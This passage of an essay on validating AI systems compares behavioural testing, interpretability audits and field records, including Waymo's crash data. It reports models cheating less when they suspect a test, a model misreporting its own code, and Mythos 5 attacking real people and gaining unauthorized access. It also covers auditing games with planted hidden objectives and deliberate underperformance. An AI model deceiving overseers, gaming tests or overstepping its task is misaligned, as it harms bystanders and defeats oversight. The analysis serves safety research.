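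About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set, are flawed. A model that solved every fair problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement, and a model might gain more from having memorized the hidden requirements than from programming better.

Judges can also miss failures. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated monitor that looks for models cheating on tests. Researchers repeatedly improved the monitor and checked it against known examples, but they still treat their counts of cheating as lower bounds. If a judge catches only half of all failures and finds none in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6/n instead of 3/n. Testers need to know what share of failures the judge catches to make this correction, and they can measure that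 share only on failures they already know about.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes nearly making this mistake in person. An automated grader had marked some of the work of Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, as cheating. The model's own account of that work was so convincing that peralice at first blamed the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's account differed from those in its code, in a way that changed what the solution did.

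### Models that recognize tests

Language models, unlike flight software, might behave differently because they are being tested. They can often recognize or suspect a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. UK AISI's accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

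In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected 96 percent of 10,000 tests, only the other 400 would be informative. Passing every test would then support an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/400, or 7,500 failures in a million uses, instead of 300 in a million. If the model suspected every test, passing them all would establish nothing about its behavior when it did not suspect one.

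The real effect may be much smaller, since a model can consider the possibility of a test and then act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance and argues that it matters more than awareness. According to cheema, in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by the model, but it published little or nothing about how the choices changed.

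A few experiments have measured the change. peralice put models in an environment that gives them an incentive to take a forbidden shortcut, then added one line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

For the newer model, an obvious test would have understated the cheating almost fivefold. This result comes from one environment in a study that took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It agrees, though, with work at the evaluation company Apollo Research. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduced it.

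But believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Testers therefore can't assume that a model always behaves better in tests than in use, or correct for the difference with a single factor.

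Testers also cannot rely on a model's output to reveal whether it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Anthropic's figure of 43 percent came from investigators who used interpretability tools to look for this awareness inside the model. This is awkward for holists, because testers may have to study the model's internal state to find out whether a test of the whole system is valid, and holists doubt that anyone can interpret that state piece by piece.

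### Adequate for a stated purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker gives the best defense of whole-system validation in *Model Evaluation* (2020). She argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, which is a different question from how accurately it represents the world. Adequacy also depends on who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. A subway map distorts distances badly but is adequate for a passenger who wants to know where to change trains.

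On this view, the compensating errors in the toy climate model are not a defect for someone who needs only the total in present conditions, but they make the model inadequate for someone who needs the total after A's contribution doubles. The holist's inability to validate the parts matters only if the model's purpose requires validating them.

This defense works well when the purpose is narrow and the conditions are stable. Suppose an insurance company wants a language model to send incoming letters to the right department and can tolerate one mistake in 1,000. The staff can check the model's choices on 3,000 randomly selected recent letters and start using it if they find no mistakes, without knowing what any neuron does. The test letters are like those the model will handle in use, the staff know the right answers, and the model is unlikely to respond to real letters as if they were a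 test. The staff can repeat the check each month in case the letters change.

Testing a whole model works less well when nobody can test it under the conditions that matter. Parker developed her view partly for climate models, whose purposes include projecting temperatures decades ahead. A model's success with past temperatures is evidence that it suits this purpose only if scientists have reason to think that whatever made it succeed will still apply in a warmer world. Such reasons usually concern particular processes, such as how clouds respond to warming, so scientists still need some way to evaluate the model's parts.

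Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose language model in advance, and even a partial list would require a great many tests. If a developer identified 1,000 uses and wanted to show that the failure rate in each was no more than one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 tests per use without a failure, or 30 million altogether. Each new version of the model would need its own tests.

A defender of Parker's view can reply that the developer need not validate the model for every use. A hospital can validate it for summarizing patient records, and a bank can validate the same model for its own purpose. This is sensible, since the people testing the model know the conditions of use and can recognize mistakes. It is probably enough for many ordinary applications.

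But the reply assumes that a model given a narrow task will fail only at that task. Mythos 5 attacked people outside its assigned task, and a score for how well it completed the task would not have counted the attack as a failure. Developers can add a separate purpose, such as "never attacks anyone outside the task". A clean run of tests provides the least assurance for this kind of purpose, because the purpose applies to every use of the model, tolerates very few failures, and concerns behavior that may depend on whether the model suspects it is being tested.

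## Audits and systems in use

Looking inside a model should help most with faults that its outputs conceal. To compare inspection with outside testing on the same model, researchers plant a fault and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

### A planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. It concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), a later study of the same objective, Marks and colleagues instilled 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models rate recipes more highly for including chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Further training taught the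 model to hide these beliefs.

Three of the four teams found the objective, so auditors can sometimes uncover what a model has learned to hide. But four teams are too few to show which tools work best. The probability of exactly three successes is 25 percent if each team has a 50 percent chance of finding the objective, and only slightly higher, 29 percent, if each has a 90 percent chance. A team also can't repeat the game once it knows the answer.

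One outside technique from this work, having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, has become a standard tool. Auditors use it because a model that withholds information in its own replies may reveal it when writing as someone else. *Diff Mining* recovers many of the 52 beliefs by comparing the fine-tuned model's scores for possible next words with those of a reference model. The words that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in another of the beliefs) and "AI".

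In a second game from 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Outside access was not enough to identify them.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used such agents to compare tools that look inside a model with tools that only test it from outside. The agents audited 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

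The researchers made four versions of each behavior. They instilled it with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It chatted with the target, used one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the planted behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Each model was audited 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

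| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks inside the model? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Completing raw text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Average of five internal tools | Yes | About 35% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
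| Steering toward honesty (one of the five) | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the top three tools did no better than chat alone. The internal tools include sparse autoencoders, "activation oracles" (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words) and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model answers.

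The internal tools' average effect combines gains on some models with losses on others. With the weaker secrecy training, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by three to four points on both kinds of model.

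The best outside tool, raw text completion, was also uneven. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of audits in the two groups of models trained on documents, presumably because those models tended to reproduce the documents. Its overall rate of 58 percent implies that it averaged only about 31 percent in the other two groups. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points in the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training.

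These results favor outside testing, but the comparison was slightly uneven. Three of the internal tools examined the model's activations on 50 general prompts, while the best outside tools had a helper that could write new prompts to follow up on the investigator's suspicions. A behavior that appears only in discussions of particular laws may not affect the activations on a general prompt.

Internal tools did help with some behaviors. One model expressed skepticism about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator identified this in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with the two best outside tools. The autoencoder found features related to AI governance, a lead the investigator confirmed by asking the model about AI policy until the bias showed.

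Investigators also missed leads. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that steering models toward honesty hurt the investigations, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled investigators.

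Auditors can't make up for a low success rate simply by repeating the audit. They learn more by changing tools, because different tools miss different behaviors. Auditors using only chat found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but found deference to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, they found the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the deference in 41.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

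Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones, since a short round of fine-tuning changes only a small and interpretable part of what a model represents. The white-box method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* relies on this. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction in each difference, which is enough to isolate the planted behavior. A fault that formed gradually throughout training might not be concentrated in this way, and an auditor would have no faultless original model to subtract.

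The investigators in AuditBench also knew there was something to find, and they were not penalized for wrong guesses. A real auditor may be examining a model with no hidden objective. The success rates don't measure how often an investigator would accuse such a model of having one, and the false confessions under steering suggest that false accusations are a real risk.

None of this amounts to modular validation. An audit searches for a fault, and a failed search supports the model only as far as the search would have found a fault that was there. If auditors think a model has a 10 percent chance of hiding something, and their method finds half of such faults without false alarms, a clean audit lowers the chance to

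0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5 percent.

If a method found only 22 percent of faults, which is the average across tools on the hardest group, the chance would still be about 8 percent.

### Evidence behind release decisions

AI developers publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its tests and known risks. Anthropic's cards from 2026 combine behavioral tests with analysis of the model's internals. Tests of Claude Mythos 5 found that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analysis indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive as it took them, which is evidence against the explanation that it didn't recognize a rule. This affects the choice of remedy, because clearer instructions might prevent an honest mistake but not a knowing violation.

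For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before its own staff could use the model as an agent. *Section 4a*, a summary of that part of the system card, reports that researchers regularly found internal representations of rule-breaking and concealment during forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model also draws on other evidence, including experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and how well the model can keep secrets or reason without writing its reasoning down. Littlewood and Strigini would expect only a modest gain from combining these kinds of evidence.

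Events outside the planned assessments then changed Anthropic's conclusion. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In three of these incidents, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

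Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had correctly identified both faults in earlier system cards, but that was not enough to predict what they would lead to once a model that should have been confined to a test could reach real targets.

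### The dispute over the mechanistic program

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, announced in December 2025 that DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. The team now judges its progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives the example of Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

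A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside.

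Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", since efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If so, good behavior in one set of tests is a poor guide to behavior in other situations, and developers need another way to predict where training will fail to generalize.

Holists can fairly cite these decisions, because both teams had put a lot of work into decomposition and had good reason to continue if they expected useful results soon. But the teams were judging what to prioritize over the next year or two, when models are advancing quickly and incidents need explaining. Their decisions are weaker evidence about whether anyone could eventually understand a whole network through its parts.

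In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, with many weak, nonlinear connections, and that scientists study such systems at a higher level than their individual parts. Meteorologists, for instance, don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules.

They also argue that advanced models are too large to summarize safely. A model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. Any summary that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Finally, they cite studies whose findings weakened or disappeared when the inputs changed. Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the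 pattern vanished with a different set of texts. A months-long study of a 70-billion-weight version of Chinchilla found components for one task, but they worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.

The weather comparison supports studying larger parts rather than giving up on parts. Meteorologists ignore individual molecules but still divide the atmosphere into clouds, winds and radiation, and climate scientists traced much of CESM2's excess warming to its treatment of ice and droplets. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend "representation engineering", which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Such a pattern is still a component in the sense used here, so they disagree with mechanistic researchers about which parts to study and how completely, not about whether to look inside. Their alternative has a mixed record. Steering is one of its main techniques,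 and in AuditBench one kind of steering was among the best internal tools and another was the worst of all.

The argument from size has a similar gap. A single paragraph can't explain an airliner either, so engineers use many documents, each about one part. That approach would work for a network only if its parts interact in few enough ways to write down. The point about unusual cases is much harder to answer. Bushnaq and colleagues' six-piece explanation of "The princess lost her" also left out much that mattered.

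Defenders of the field reply that outside testing also fails. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, cites an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only when users complained. The example shows that the tests missed a fault, but not that inspection would have caught it. AuditBench's investigators did reliably find flattery through ordinary chat, although they knew that each model was hiding something.

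Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the premise that a network contains explanations people can extract and understand, which Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt. This argument over principle is unlikely to be settled without better results. AuditBench supports the critics' claim that current internal tools add little on average, but their description of the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent" is too strong. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted a failure of a whole sparse model from one of its circuits. A tool that raises detection from 1 audit in 16 to 14 in 16 is also useful, even if another tool does slightly better.

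### Waymo's record on city streets

Driverless cars provide a different kind of evidence, a long record of actual use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 82 percent fewer. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used legally required crash reports and published the data so that others can repeat the calculation. It also adjusted the human crash rate for where in each city its cars drive most and for unreported injury crashes.

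An outside study found broadly similar results. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024. The cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover later years and a different type of crash, so both results could be correct.

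This is strong validation for city driving, and it requires no knowledge of how the software works inside. It is less conclusive about fatal crashes. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The benefit also varies by type of crash. The cars were in 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

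### Construction zones on freeways

The figures for human drivers in Waymo's comparison leave out freeways, where its cars had driven relatively few miles. On April 11, 2026, one Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures for closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into active construction lanes.

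*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, attributes the fault to software that was failing to recognize the construction zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo installed new software between June 16 and June 29 to correct both problems and began returning to freeways on June 25.

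On November 5, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the Route 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions, and it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

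These events are consistent with the 82 percent figure, because an overall crash rate mostly reflects common conditions and can hide a serious fault in rare ones. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves some unusual condition. A record of 271.3 million miles would then include about 27,000 such miles. Even if none of them led to an injury crash, the 3/n bound would rule out only rates above about 110 injury crashes per million miles, which is more than 160 times Waymo's overall rate. The record provides no direct evidence about conditions it leaves out altogether, such as freeways.

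Even if the crash rate had included freeways, it would have missed this fault, because entering a closure without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. Regulators noticed the fault because they were looking at whether the cars stayed out of places where people were working.

The 13 spring incidents happened on only three days, so they are not 13 independent failures. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure.

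Waymo's diagnosis in June was the kind of component-level explanation that holists doubt engineers can give. The company identified recognition and priorities as possible causes and made specific repairs. The repairs did not prevent a similar failure in November, perhaps because the diagnosis was incomplete or because the new closure involved something else. Before it allows driverless freeway rides again, the state wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A total of safe miles cannot meet this requirement, because the state is asking for tests of particular abilities.

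A field record is also slow to accumulate, and the system can change in the meantime. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover every software release since driverless service began. Waymo says that dividing them by release would leave too few miles for reliable statistics, so the record does not describe any single version. Before each release, the company relies on a "safety case", an argument that breaks down the possible hazards and presents evidence that their risk is acceptable. It later uses the crash record to check that process.

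Language models change even faster. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, with two versions in between. Customers would probably move on to the next version before they had used one of these models long enough to reveal a rare fault.
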